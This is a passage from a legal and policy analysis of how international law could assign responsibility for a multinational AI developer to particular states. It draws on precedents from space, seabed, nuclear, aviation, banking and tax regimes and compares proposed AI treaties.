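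A developer is in more trouble if one state orders what another forbids. Some governments create this conflict deliberately through blocking laws, which forbid people from obeying certain foreign laws or orders.

In January 2021, China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules covering foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company affected by such a law must report it within 30 days, and the ministry can then forbid compliance. If someone complies anyway, a Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue in a Chinese court. The American rule on remote access to chips fits the ministry's description of such laws quite well, since it can prevent a Beijing developer from renting computing power from a Malaysian company. A Malaysian operator with no business in China could ignore a Chinese judgment, but an American cloud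 company with Chinese customers might not.

China also restricts sending evidence abroad. Article 36 of its 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the sample developer's parent kept the records of a training run in Beijing, it would need that approval to give them to an American prosecutor.

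The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, prevents the enforcement of foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover their losses. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would cause serious damage. The annex does not include the American rules on AI chips, so a European data centre can follow them without breaching the statute.

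Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. This applies to demands that American investigators make under the CLOUD Act. A company may still hand over the data if another part of the regulation allows it. Records of how many chips a customer used are rarely personal data, but employees' messages are, and training data often contains personal data.

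### How courts weigh the conflict

American courts can order a company to produce documents even when a foreign blocking law forbids it. The Supreme Court held this in *Aérospatiale*, a 1987 case about a French law. The Court said judges should consider how important and specific the request is, where the documents originated, whether there is another way to get them, and which country's interests would suffer more.

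A case involving three Chinese banks illustrates the usual result. American investigators wanted records about a Hong Kong company suspected of moving money for North Korea. The banks said that Chinese law barred them from handing over the records and that the investigators should ask the Chinese government under a treaty. A federal court in Washington found that such requests had rarely worked and that the United States had a stronger interest than China, because the money might support nuclear weapons. In April 2019 the court fined each bank $50,000 a day until it complied, and an appeal court upheld the fines in July.

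Foreign law carries more weight when it required the conduct at issue. In 2021 another American appeal court threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, because it found that Chinese law had required them to. A developer could use this argument if its home state had ordered it to train a model in a particular way, but it would have a weaker case if it merely wanted to keep the logs secret.

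European courts also consider what a company could lose by obeying the blocking statute. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch, and the bank sued under the statute. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally cancel such a contract without giving a reason, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions. The court also told the German judges to consider, before restoring the contracts, the losses this might cause Telekom, whose parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

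An AI agreement could prevent many of these conflicts. Article 48 allows demands based on an international agreement, and China's Data Security Law also provides for requests under treaties. If China and the United States both joined the AI agreement, they could authorise developers in advance to disclose specified records to inspectors. The sample developer would then have no conflicting orders about those records to resolve in court.

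### Whether moving still works

After the Manus decision, some observers concluded that a developer could no longer change its state by moving. China's AI companies seem to have taken the decision as a serious warning. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says Beijing had also warned founders in March against transferring talent abroad. However, Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open' to foreign tech* that in May an NDRC spokesman denied that the government had ever told technology companies to refuse foreign investment.

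Other companies have moved with less trouble. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos, began in Shenzhen in 2020 and later moved its headquarters to Los Angeles. Benchmark led an investment in HeyGen in 2024 and one in Manus the following year. Neither China nor the United States seems to have blocked the move. HeyGen left before Beijing became so protective of AI companies, and it did not sell itself to an American technology giant.

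Yandex, a Russian technology group, separated more completely from its Dutch parent company. In 2024 the parent sold its Russian businesses to Russian investors for about $5.4 billion, well below their market value. It kept some businesses outside Russia, including a cloud company, and renamed itself Nebius, with headquarters in Amsterdam. It now runs AI data centres for American and other customers. The Russian government accepted the separation, probably because the search engine and the Russian AI models stayed in Russia.

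Moves between friendly states attract even less attention. Poolside, an American company that develops AI models that write software, announced in 2023 that it was moving its headquarters to Paris, and no government seems to have objected. Uncontested moves rarely make the news, so moves probably fail less often than the known cases suggest.

Even Manus seems to have moved without interference from Beijing. The interference began when it sold itself to Meta, while its founders could still be called to a meeting in Beijing. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about Shein and TikTok, whose moves to Singapore did not free them from the influence of Beijing or Washington. Moving can give a developer a new home state, but the old one may keep power over it for as long as it can act against the developer's founders, investors or revenue.

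It can be unclear which state is responsible for a developer soon after it moves. If investors in London bought the sample developer and ran it from there, the American chip rule would no longer treat it as Chinese, but China might still order the buyers to return it. The United Kingdom would struggle to supervise a company that it might lose within months. An AI agreement could require China to raise any objection within a fixed period and to remain responsible for the developer until the British government took over.

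## How other regimes divide one activity among several states

China, Singapore and the United States all had ties to Manus, and no treaty determined which of them should answer for it. Governments have settled the same question for satellites, seabed mining, weapons materials, aircraft, banks and corporate tax. They have used six different rules, which would assign the sample developer to different states.

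### Joint responsibility: spacecraft

Under Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. This is a large exception to the general rule that a private company's conduct is not attributable to a state. The treaty also requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorise and continually supervise companies' activities, but does not define the term. It could mean the state where the company is registered, the state where its engineers control the satellite, or the state from which the rocket takes off. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes from national practice that one private activity can have more than one appropriate state.

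Neither the United States nor India stopped Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, from launching four unlicensed satellites. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to license the satellites, which were so small that other operators might have been unable to track them. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit the following month. The United States formally supervised the company and India controlled the rocket, but nobody checked before the launch whether the satellites had an American license. Swarm later agreed to pay a penalty of $900,000.

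The 1972 *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* requires launching states to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Launching states include those that procured the launch or provided the territory for it. If several states launch an object together, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured state can claim the full amount from any one of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

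Canada made the best-known claim after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over the country's north in January 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union was the only launching state, so the case did not test how several states would split a compensation payment.

A launching state keeps that status even if someone else buys the satellite. The Dutch company New Skies took over several satellites in orbit in 1998. The Netherlands later told the United Nations that it was responsible for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty but was not a launching state. Anyone injured by one of the satellites would therefore have had to seek compensation under the 1972 Liability Convention from the launching states, which no longer supervised its operation.

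An equivalent AI rule would make Malaysia liable for the sample developer's training run because Malaysia provided the territory. Singapore and China might also be liable if a company's purchase of computing power counted as procurement by its home state. Whether a company's purchase counts in this way is unsettled even for satellites. *A new look at the "launching State"* (Schrogl and Davies, 2002) describes a United Nations working group that spent three years reviewing the concept, but the treaty definition has stayed the same.

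If the finished model caused $900 million of damage in Germany, Germany could claim all of it from Malaysia, which would then have to seek contributions from Singapore and China. This makes recovery easier for Germany but exposes Malaysia to the full claim. Malaysia might protect itself as several spacefaring countries do, by making companies buy insurance and promise to reimburse the government. But compensation comes after the harm, and joint liability does not require any of the three states to inspect the training run beforehand.

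### Sponsorship by every connected state: the deep seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a mining company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the regulator, the International Seabed Authority, before it can start work on the international seabed. The company's state of nationality must sponsor it. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it as well.

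Sponsorship is voluntary, but a sponsoring state must sign a certificate declaring that it "assumes responsibility". If the state later withdraws, its sponsorship normally ends after six months, and the company loses its contract unless it finds a new sponsor in that time. The old sponsor still answers for obligations that arose during its sponsorship. An AI agreement could use a similar rule when a developer changes states.

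Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) in 2008. It later worried that an accident might cost "more than it actually has", and in 2010 it proposed seeking a legal opinion. The Authority's council put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Chamber answered them in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

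According to the Chamber, a sponsor has a duty of due diligence. It must do its utmost to make the company obey the rules, but it does not guarantee the result. It must adopt laws and administrative measures, which may include active supervision, and keep them up to date. A contract with the company is not enough, because other states could not enforce it and might never see it. The required care increases with the risk, so a sponsor must take more care over mining than over exploration.

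A sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it neglected its duty and that neglect caused the damage. If two states sponsor a company, they are jointly and severally liable. A careful sponsor pays nothing, even when the company cannot cover the damage. If a company with $100 million caused $500 million of damage despite good supervision, the victims would bear the remaining $400 million. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund.

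The Chamber did not give Nauru a lighter standard for developing countries. It reasoned that companies from rich states would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls", and it wanted to prevent the spread of sponsors "of convenience". It accepted that some duties, including the precautionary approach to uncertain risks, can vary with a state's capabilities, but the basic duty to supervise is the same for every state.

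### The Metals Company

NORI now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns Tonga Offshore Mining. Both subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that a third subsidiary has applied to the United States for permission to mine areas that overlap substantially with those of the other two. The United States has not joined the Convention and relies on its own 1980 seabed mining law.

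The Chamber's opinion suggests that NORI should have two sponsors, since a Canadian company owns all of it. Yet the Authority has accepted Nauru alone. This makes sense if "effective control" means the legal power of the state that registered the company, but if it means ownership and direction, Canada should be a sponsor too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that the Authority's members were still discussing the term in July, fifteen years after the opinion. The Netherlands wanted a standard in place before the Authority considered any application to mine. In March, the members had also failed to settle what liability statements parent companies should give.

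That same month, the Authority told NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining that they needed "specific attention" for possible breaches of their contracts. It asked whether they had helped, directly or indirectly, with mining outside the Convention. Both companies sued in June, arguing that the process was unfair. In an interim ruling on 18 July in NORI's case, the Seabed Disputes Chamber refused to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that two days later the Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, and that some of its members criticised the decision.

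PINA, a Pacific news agency, reports that Nauru, which the tribunal's documents now call Naoero, sent its vice-president to support NORI in court. A sponsor may reasonably object to an unfair inquiry, but the Convention also obliges sponsors to help the Authority secure compliance, and Nauru has an interest that conflicts with that duty. Fuatai, a reporter for RNZ Pacific, describes Nauru and Tonga as also being partners in the company's American plan. A small state that depends on one company for a new industry may be more willing to defend that company than to inspect it.

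The American application was still pending in late 2026. Conservation groups sued on 30 September over the first step towards an exploration licence, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company expects an answer on both exploration and mining by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority cannot discipline the United States, so it must work through its own members and contractors. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, wants states to restrain companies such as Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch firm that has agreed to supply the equipment.

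The Chamber has not yet decided whether NORI answers for what its American sister company does. Antsygina notes that one judge raised the possibility of "an evasion of treaty obligations" through separate companies. The *Barcelona Traction* judges gave a similar reason for piercing the corporate veil.

Under a sponsorship rule, the sample developer would need Singapore to sponsor it and, if Chinese control counted, China too. The United Kingdom and Malaysia would have no role. If China had not joined the agreement, a literal copy of the seabed rule would let Singapore sponsor the developer alone, because the controlling state must also sponsor only if it is a member. An AI agreement could prevent this by refusing any developer whose controlling state has not joined. The group could still train through a sister company in a non-member state, as The Metals Company hopes to mine through its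 American subsidiary.

### Catch-all wording: nuclear material and chemical weapons

Most states have promised not to make nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement covers all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The drafters evidently wanted to stop a state from escaping inspection by moving a programme abroad or disputing who formally owned it.

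In practice, responsibility for nuclear material depends mostly on whose territory it is in. A Russian state company owns Turkey's Akkuyu nuclear plant and supplies its fuel, but Turkey has to declare the material there and admit the IAEA's inspectors. When material is shipped abroad, the standard IAEA agreement keeps the exporting state responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. A state does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory. If both the exporting and importing states have such agreements, one of them is always responsible for the shipment.

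Broad wording on territory and control does not help if the agreement covers the wrong activity. In October 2003 officials found parts for uranium centrifuges on a ship bound for Libya. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The company said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. The factory was on Malaysian territory, but ordinary safeguards apply to nuclear material, and the factory had none. Malaysian police found no breach of Malaysian law by the company, and the country did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it covered completed training runs but not, for example, the transfer of half-trained models.

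Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban the activities the convention prohibits by anyone on its territory or in other places under its jurisdiction, and not to permit them in any place under its control. Members must also extend their criminal law to such activities by their nationals anywhere in the world. This last duty covers only natural persons, so a state need not apply it to a company that operates abroad.

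The case of the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat shows what such jurisdiction can achieve. In the 1980s he sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. He lived in Iraq for years and returned to the Netherlands in 2003. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years, which an appeal court later raised to 17. The prosecutors used older Dutch law on war crimes because his sales predated the Convention. The Netherlands could try him only because he had come back.

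If an AI agreement combined both texts, Malaysia would answer for what happened in the data centre. The United Kingdom would answer for the work in London and have to punish British researchers who did forbidden work in Beijing. Singapore's duty would depend on whether a company's Singaporean nationality is enough to put its foreign training run under Singapore's "jurisdiction". The American government probably would not answer for the cloud company's site under the word "control", because the company, not the government, controls it.

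This wording suits a complete ban, because every state can forbid the same thing without consulting the others. It suits licensing less well. If Malaysia approves the sample developer's run and the United Kingdom forbids the developer's staff to take part, the wording does not determine whose decision prevails.

### Transfer by agreement: leased aircraft

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. That state must make sure that the aircraft is airworthy and its crew qualified. This duty became harder to carry out when airlines began to lease planes from foreign owners. A plane on the Irish register might spend ten years flying between cities in Brazil, where Brazilian inspectors had daily access to it that Irish inspectors lacked.

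Article 83 bis, which came into force in 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some or all of these duties, by written agreement, to the state where the airline has its principal place of business. The state of registry then no longer answers for the duties it has transferred. Other member states must recognise the transfer once the two governments have registered the agreement with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and it is public, or once one of them has notified those states directly. The aircraft carries a certified summary of the agreement, so an inspector at a foreign airport can see which state is responsible for which duties.

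An agreement between Bermuda and Russia divided oversight of more than 700 planes that foreign lessors had put on Bermuda's register for Russian airlines. Russia oversaw their operation, while Bermuda kept responsibility for airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions cut off spare parts and technical support, and Bermuda could no longer be confident that the planes were safe. It suspended their airworthiness certificates on 12 March. Within days, Russia passed a law letting airlines put leased planes on its own register, and many of the planes kept flying. ICAO objected because the Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be on two registers at once.

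The agreement between Bermuda and Russia had worked for over twenty years because both aviation authorities cooperated. When they stopped cooperating, Bermuda was legally responsible for planes that were in Russia. It could still usefully warn other countries, but it could not ground a flight from Moscow to Sochi.

Rented compute is similar in that the equipment is registered in one state and the company using it may be based in another. Malaysia could keep its duties at the data centre but transfer to Singapore or China the duty to evaluate the finished model. It would publish the transfer so that other members knew whom to ask. If neither state accepted, Malaysia would keep the duty and could refuse to let the run start. A small host could therefore get help without leaving the model unsupervised.

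The transfer is harder for compute because a data centre may have hundreds of customers who come and go within an hour, while a leased aircraft normally has one operator for years. Governments could not negotiate over each customer, so they would need a standing agreement that applied only to large runs. Officials in the operator's country can also inspect an aircraft when it flies there, but the chips stay in Malaysia, so Singapore's inspectors would need a right to visit them or receive their logs.

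An airline whose plane crashes loses customers, aircraft and perhaps its licence, so it usually wants competent oversight. A developer has less to lose from a lenient supervisor, and one with subsidiaries in several countries could ask Malaysia to transfer supervision to whichever of those countries has the weakest oversight. The aviation rule limits this by tying the transfer to the airline's principal place of business, and an AI agreement would need a similar restriction.

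### Home supervision with a host check: banks

An international bank can hide losses at a branch in one country from inspectors in another. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that first met in 1975, addressed this by dividing supervision between the host country, which watches the local office, and the home country, which watches the whole group. From 1983 the Committee's guidance called for consolidated supervision, in which the home supervisor examines the group's worldwide accounts together.

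The structure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) defeated this arrangement. Its Pakistani founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, set up a holding company in Luxembourg with two banking subsidiaries, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran the group from London, and it had offices in about 70 countries. Until 1987, one accounting firm audited the Luxembourg bank and another audited the Cayman bank, so neither saw everything.

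Luxembourg was BCCI's natural home supervisor, but the group's top company was not legally a bank, and about 98 per cent of its business was elsewhere. Luxembourg's supervisors had few staff and wanted the Bank of England to take the lead. The Bank was reluctant to take on a worldwide group that was not British. Supervisors from several countries then formed a college to share information. This was an improvement, but no member had a duty to examine the whole group. On 5 July 1991, after auditors had reported huge fraud, authorities in several countries closed BCCI's offices. Thousands of depositors lost access to their money, and the liquidators spent two decades recovering what they could.

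In 1992 the Basel Committee issued four minimum standards. A home authority capable of consolidated supervision should supervise every international bank. Both the home and the host authority should consent before the bank opens an office abroad. The home authority should have the right to collect information from that office. If the host finds that any of these conditions is not met, it can impose restrictions or refuse entry. The standards are not legally binding, but major financial centres have adopted much of them. A 1995 European directive went further and required a bank's head office to be in the same member state as its registered office, which would have ruled out BCCI's arrangement.

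The sample developer's ties are scattered much as BCCI's were. Under the 1992 standards, China, as the parent's home state, would supervise the group. Malaysia would assess whether China did this capably, and could refuse to host the run if China did not. The UK could likewise refuse to let the developer open a London laboratory.

The host's check is valuable because it works even when the home state is outside the agreement. If China had not joined, Malaysia could turn the developer away because no member supervised the group. But the host has to be willing to lose the business. London's supervisors knew of serious problems at BCCI well before they closed it, and the bank employed many people in the city. A Malaysian official who doubted Beijing's supervision would face similar commercial pressure, and would also risk diplomatic trouble by telling China so.

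### Ranked claims with a backstop: the minimum tax

More than 140 countries and territories negotiated rules for a global minimum tax of 15 per cent on groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. As with multinational AI developers, several states can have good claims to one company. The rules rank these claims, so that a state collects the tax only if those ahead of it have not.

Suppose that the sample developer's group is large enough and has a Malaysian subsidiary with a profit of $100 million. The subsidiary pays $9 million in tax, an effective rate of 9 per cent. Leaving aside a deduction for local wages and equipment, the group owes another 6 points:

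(15% − 9%) × $100 million = $6 million

| Order | Who may collect the $6 million | Result for the sample developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | The state where the profit arose, through a domestic top-up tax | Malaysia |
| Second | The ultimate parent's state, or the next parent's state down the chain if that state has no such charge | China, or otherwise Singapore if the Singaporean company owns the subsidiary |
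| Third | Other states where the group operates, in shares that depend on staff and equipment | The United Kingdom and European Union members that apply the charge |

Malaysia introduced its own top-up tax in 2025, so it would collect the full amount. If it had not, the claim would pass to the parent's state. China does not seem to have introduced the necessary charge, but Singapore has, and it could collect as the home of an intermediate parent. If neither had the charge, the claim would pass to countries where the group has staff and equipment. Half of each country's share depends on the number of employees and half on the value of tangible assets. If only the United Kingdom and Germany applied the charge, and the United Kingdom had 80 per cent of the two countries' combined staff and 40 per cent of their combined assets, it would receive 60 per cent of the money:

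½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%, or $3.6 million

The ranking gives Malaysia a good reason to charge the top-up tax itself. The company will pay the $6 million anyway, so if Malaysia leaves its rate at 9 per cent, the revenue goes to another government. This is why many low-tax countries introduced top-up taxes soon after the rules appeared. The group cannot avoid the tax by moving its registration to a country that ignores the agreement if it keeps enough staff and property in a country that applies the last charge.

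The United States objected to foreign governments taxing American groups in this way. In 2025 Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries that did so, but dropped the plan after the G7 agreed to a compromise. In January 2026 the wider group of countries approved a "side-by-side" arrangement. For financial years from 2026, it exempts the US and foreign profits of groups with an American ultimate parent from both the parent-state charge and the charge by other countries.

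A Malaysian subsidiary of an American group would still pay Malaysia's domestic top-up tax. If the subsidiary were in a country without such a tax, nobody would collect the missing 6 points under the global rules. The main argument for the exemption was that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax pools income from many countries, so high taxes in one can make up for low taxes in another. The exemption therefore weakened the backstop for companies from the country with the most power to demand an exemption. An AI agreement might face the same pressure, since the United States has most of the world's AI compute.

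Applied to AI, the ranking would give Malaysia the first duty to inspect the sample developer's run. If Malaysia failed to do so, the duty would pass to China, then to Singapore, and then to the United Kingdom and the European Union. But Malaysia would lose its incentive to act, because an inspection costs money instead of raising it as a tax does. The agreement would have to restore that incentive, perhaps by letting the state that stepped in charge the developer a fee and by barring the host state from receiving new chips until it resumed its duties.

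A backstop state can also fill a gap in tax collection more easily than a gap in AI supervision. British tax officials can collect a Malaysian shortfall from a bank account in London, but British AI inspectors can't make up for a missing inspection in Malaysia by inspecting a London office more closely. The backstop state might have to forbid staff to work on the model or block its sale, which is cruder than supervising the run.

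### The six rules compared

The differences are clearest if China, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States stay out and only the United Kingdom and the European Union join.

| Rule | Who answers for the sample developer if every state joins | Coverage if only the UK and EU join | Clarity | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint responsibility | Malaysia, and perhaps Singapore and China | Probably none | Good for the victim, poor for supervisors | Hard after the run begins, since later sales change nothing |
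| Sponsorship | Singapore and China | None | Good, except on "effective control" | Easy through a sister company in a non-member state |
| Catch-all wording | Malaysia and the UK for their parts, perhaps Singapore | Only the work in London and the acts of members' nationals | Poor, because duties overlap | Hard for individuals, easier for companies |
| Transfer by agreement | Malaysia, or whichever state accepts a transfer | None | Very good if transfers are public | Moderate, because developers may seek a lenient supervisor |
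| Home supervision | China, with checks by Malaysia and the UK | A check in London, but no home supervisor | Fair, until the home state is disputed | Easy if hosts do not use their veto |
| Ranked claims | Malaysia, then China, Singapore, and the UK and EU | The UK and EU answer for the whole run | Very good, because the order is fixed | Hard, unless a powerful state wins an exemption |

Only the ranked rule gives the developer a responsible state whenever the agreement includes a place where it has staff or equipment. That advantage depends on the last state having something to withhold from the developer. If the developer moved its researchers from London to Singapore and gave up any other staff and equipment in Europe, the tax formula would allocate nothing to the United Kingdom or the EU, even if the developer still had millions of European customers. An AI version of the formula could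 also count customers.

The sponsorship rule requires a commitment before work begins, which the ranked rule does not. Under a ranking, responsibility can pass to Singapore after Malaysia has failed, but by then the run may be over. States could combine the two rules by requiring a sponsor's written acceptance before a large run starts and using a fixed order to decide who must act if the sponsor stops supervising. The aviation rule could supply the public record of any handover. The combination would take longer to negotiate than any one rule, and the states involved would still have to agree on what "effective control" means.

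## How proposed AI agreements would assign developers and compute

Four international AI agreements that researchers proposed from 2023 to 2025 would apply to a company like the sample developer, but they take different approaches to it. Most rely on the word "jurisdiction" without defining it. None ranks the states that have a claim to the developer, as the minimum tax does, or requires a state to sponsor it, as the seabed convention does.

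### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. The IAIO would check whether each state had adopted common safety rules for civilian AI and could enforce them, much as international bodies already audit states on aviation, shipping and money laundering. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those states.

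Both bans could be conditions of certification. Punishing another state for breaking an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government hopes that others will make it. Under this scheme, a government would have to change its own trade law to avoid punishing the offender, and doing so would risk its own certification.

Each certified state would issue separate licences for powerful models (such as those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations), for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed firm and would have to report customers that were training advanced models.

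Malaysia would clearly license the sample developer's data centre, but it is less clear which state would license the developer. The proposal refers to "the state which holds jurisdiction over those firms" and to a "home state" that would impose the penalties. Both phrases imply that a firm has one such state, and the licensing scheme contains no rule for choosing among several. Singapore, China and the United Kingdom could each demand a licence. If Malaysia accepted a licence from any certified state, the developer could apply wherever the terms were easiest. Common standards would limit this advantage, but they are only minimums, so some states would still be stricter than others.

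The import ban uses a more precise connecting factor, the place of training. Importing states would require any AI involved in developing a product to be "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction". For the sample developer, that jurisdiction is Malaysia, regardless of where the company is registered or where its parent is based. A broader version elsewhere in the proposal would require a product's whole supply chain to be in certified states. If Malaysia were certified and Singapore were not, European officials would have to admit the model under the narrow version but could refuse it under the broad one.

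The import ban could also affect models that nobody sells. If a carmaker designed a car with an AI model from an uncertified state, other countries could refuse to import the car. Customs officers could not tell from inspecting the car that the model had been used, so they would depend on the manufacturer's records. Trager and colleagues describe how the timber trade audits every company that handles certified wood. A similar system for AI would be a much larger task because it would have to cover every firm that used a model in its design work.

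A state that failed to supervise its companies would lose its certificate, which would penalize all of those companies. If the IAIO decertified Malaysia because of the sample developer, American companies that trained models in Malaysia would also lose their European customers, so they would have good reason to press Malaysia to act. The penalty is less credible against a large economy because, as Trager and colleagues accept, the departure of a few key markets could start a wider collapse.

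Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme and use trade to draw in the rest. There is some support for this in the share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering, which rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, although this doesn't measure how much money was laundered. Countries that lacked inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them. Malaysia could do this, but would still have to punish any violations itself.

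### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025), provides a full draft text. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work.

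| Duty | Key words in the draft | Connecting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Territory and jurisdiction |
| Ban or report training runs | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Jurisdiction |
| Declare clusters of chips | "within their jurisdiction" | Jurisdiction |
| Restrict sales of chips | "entities outside a Party State" | Location of the buyer |
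| Ban dangerous research | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Jurisdiction |
| Admit inspectors at short notice | "the nation in which the site is present" | Territory |
| Remove chips before leaving the agreement | "from its territory" | Territory |

None of the draft's fifteen articles assigns responsibility by a company's nationality or place of incorporation. Article I lists borders and jurisdictions separately, as does a companion version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This suggests that a state's jurisdiction extends past its borders, perhaps to its companies abroad. On that reading, both Malaysia and Singapore would have to stop the sample developer's run, whereas only Malaysia would if jurisdiction means territory.

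The planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is 200 times the limit, so no state could approve it. A run of 10²³ operations would be lawful with approval. The responsible party would have to report the run and give the technical body access to all the training code and data before it started. Malaysia has neither the code nor the data, so it would have to get them from the developer and refuse to approve the run if the developer withheld them.

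American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The Chinese inspector would be judging a company with a Chinese parent, and the American inspector would be judging a customer of an American cloud company. Either inspector could refuse, which would limit how far one country could favour its own business. Malaysia and Singapore would have no inspectors in this procedure.

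The draft handles split runs well. Its thresholds apply to the whole run, so dividing 2 × 10²⁶ operations among four countries would not bring the run below the limit. A party must also declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and each of the four sites would have about 14,500. Staying at or below 16 per site would take more than 3,600 sites, and chips "networked to perform workloads together" would still count as one cluster under the definition.

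Another clause, which requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, is harder to apply. If British intelligence found the sample developer's run in Malaysia, the United Kingdom would have a duty to stop it there, but could not lawfully do so without Malaysia's consent. The clause is presumably meant to cover only runs within a party's own jurisdiction, but it contains no such limit.

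The rules on research come closest to dealing with multinational companies. Parties must not assist banned research, for example by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by supplying chips. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule covers a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state answers for its own part. If the sample developer worked on a banned method of training across distant sites, Singapore would answer for the funding, the United Kingdom for the researchers and Malaysia for the site. The article on training runs has no equivalent list of banned forms of assistance.

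Inspectors could also interview researchers, and each researcher's "home state" could oversee the interview. The home state of an Indian citizen who works in London might be India or the United Kingdom.

A member that suspected a breach would complain to whichever party it held responsible. That party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the United Kingdom complained to Malaysia, for example, Malaysia might reply that Singapore should have stopped its own company. The Executive Council, which acts by consensus, would then have to settle the question. China could therefore block a finding about a developer run from Beijing, and the United States could block one about an American cloud company.

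### The compute cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter proposal with a similar aim. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. The main ban has no connecting factor. Each party undertakes to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of such systems, presumably as far as its own law extends.

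Because the proposal covers possession and use, it would place duties on several of the states where a company operates. If the sample developer finished its model in Malaysia, the United Kingdom would have to stop the London researchers from keeping a copy, and European governments would have to stop customers from using it. The MIRI draft's article on training runs would require neither.

Other duties depend on territory. Parties would report "the amount and locations" of large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate terms for outside investigators to work "within their borders". A separate article makes each party responsible for regulating developers that carry out dangerous activities under its "jurisdiction". As in the MIRI draft, Malaysia would certainly be responsible and Singapore might be.

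The definition of a whistleblower shows how a territorial test can fail. It covers people who report dangerous work to the state "within whose borders" the work takes place, or to a trusted international agency. A researcher in London who learned of an illegal run in Malaysia would qualify by telling Malaysian officials, but apparently not by telling British officials, who are nearer and better able to protect the researcher from the employer.

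The treaty would leave enforcement mostly for later. Parties would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where China and the United States have vetoes, and would negotiate over creating an enforcement agency. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The text does not specify which party answers when a multinational developer breaks the ban.

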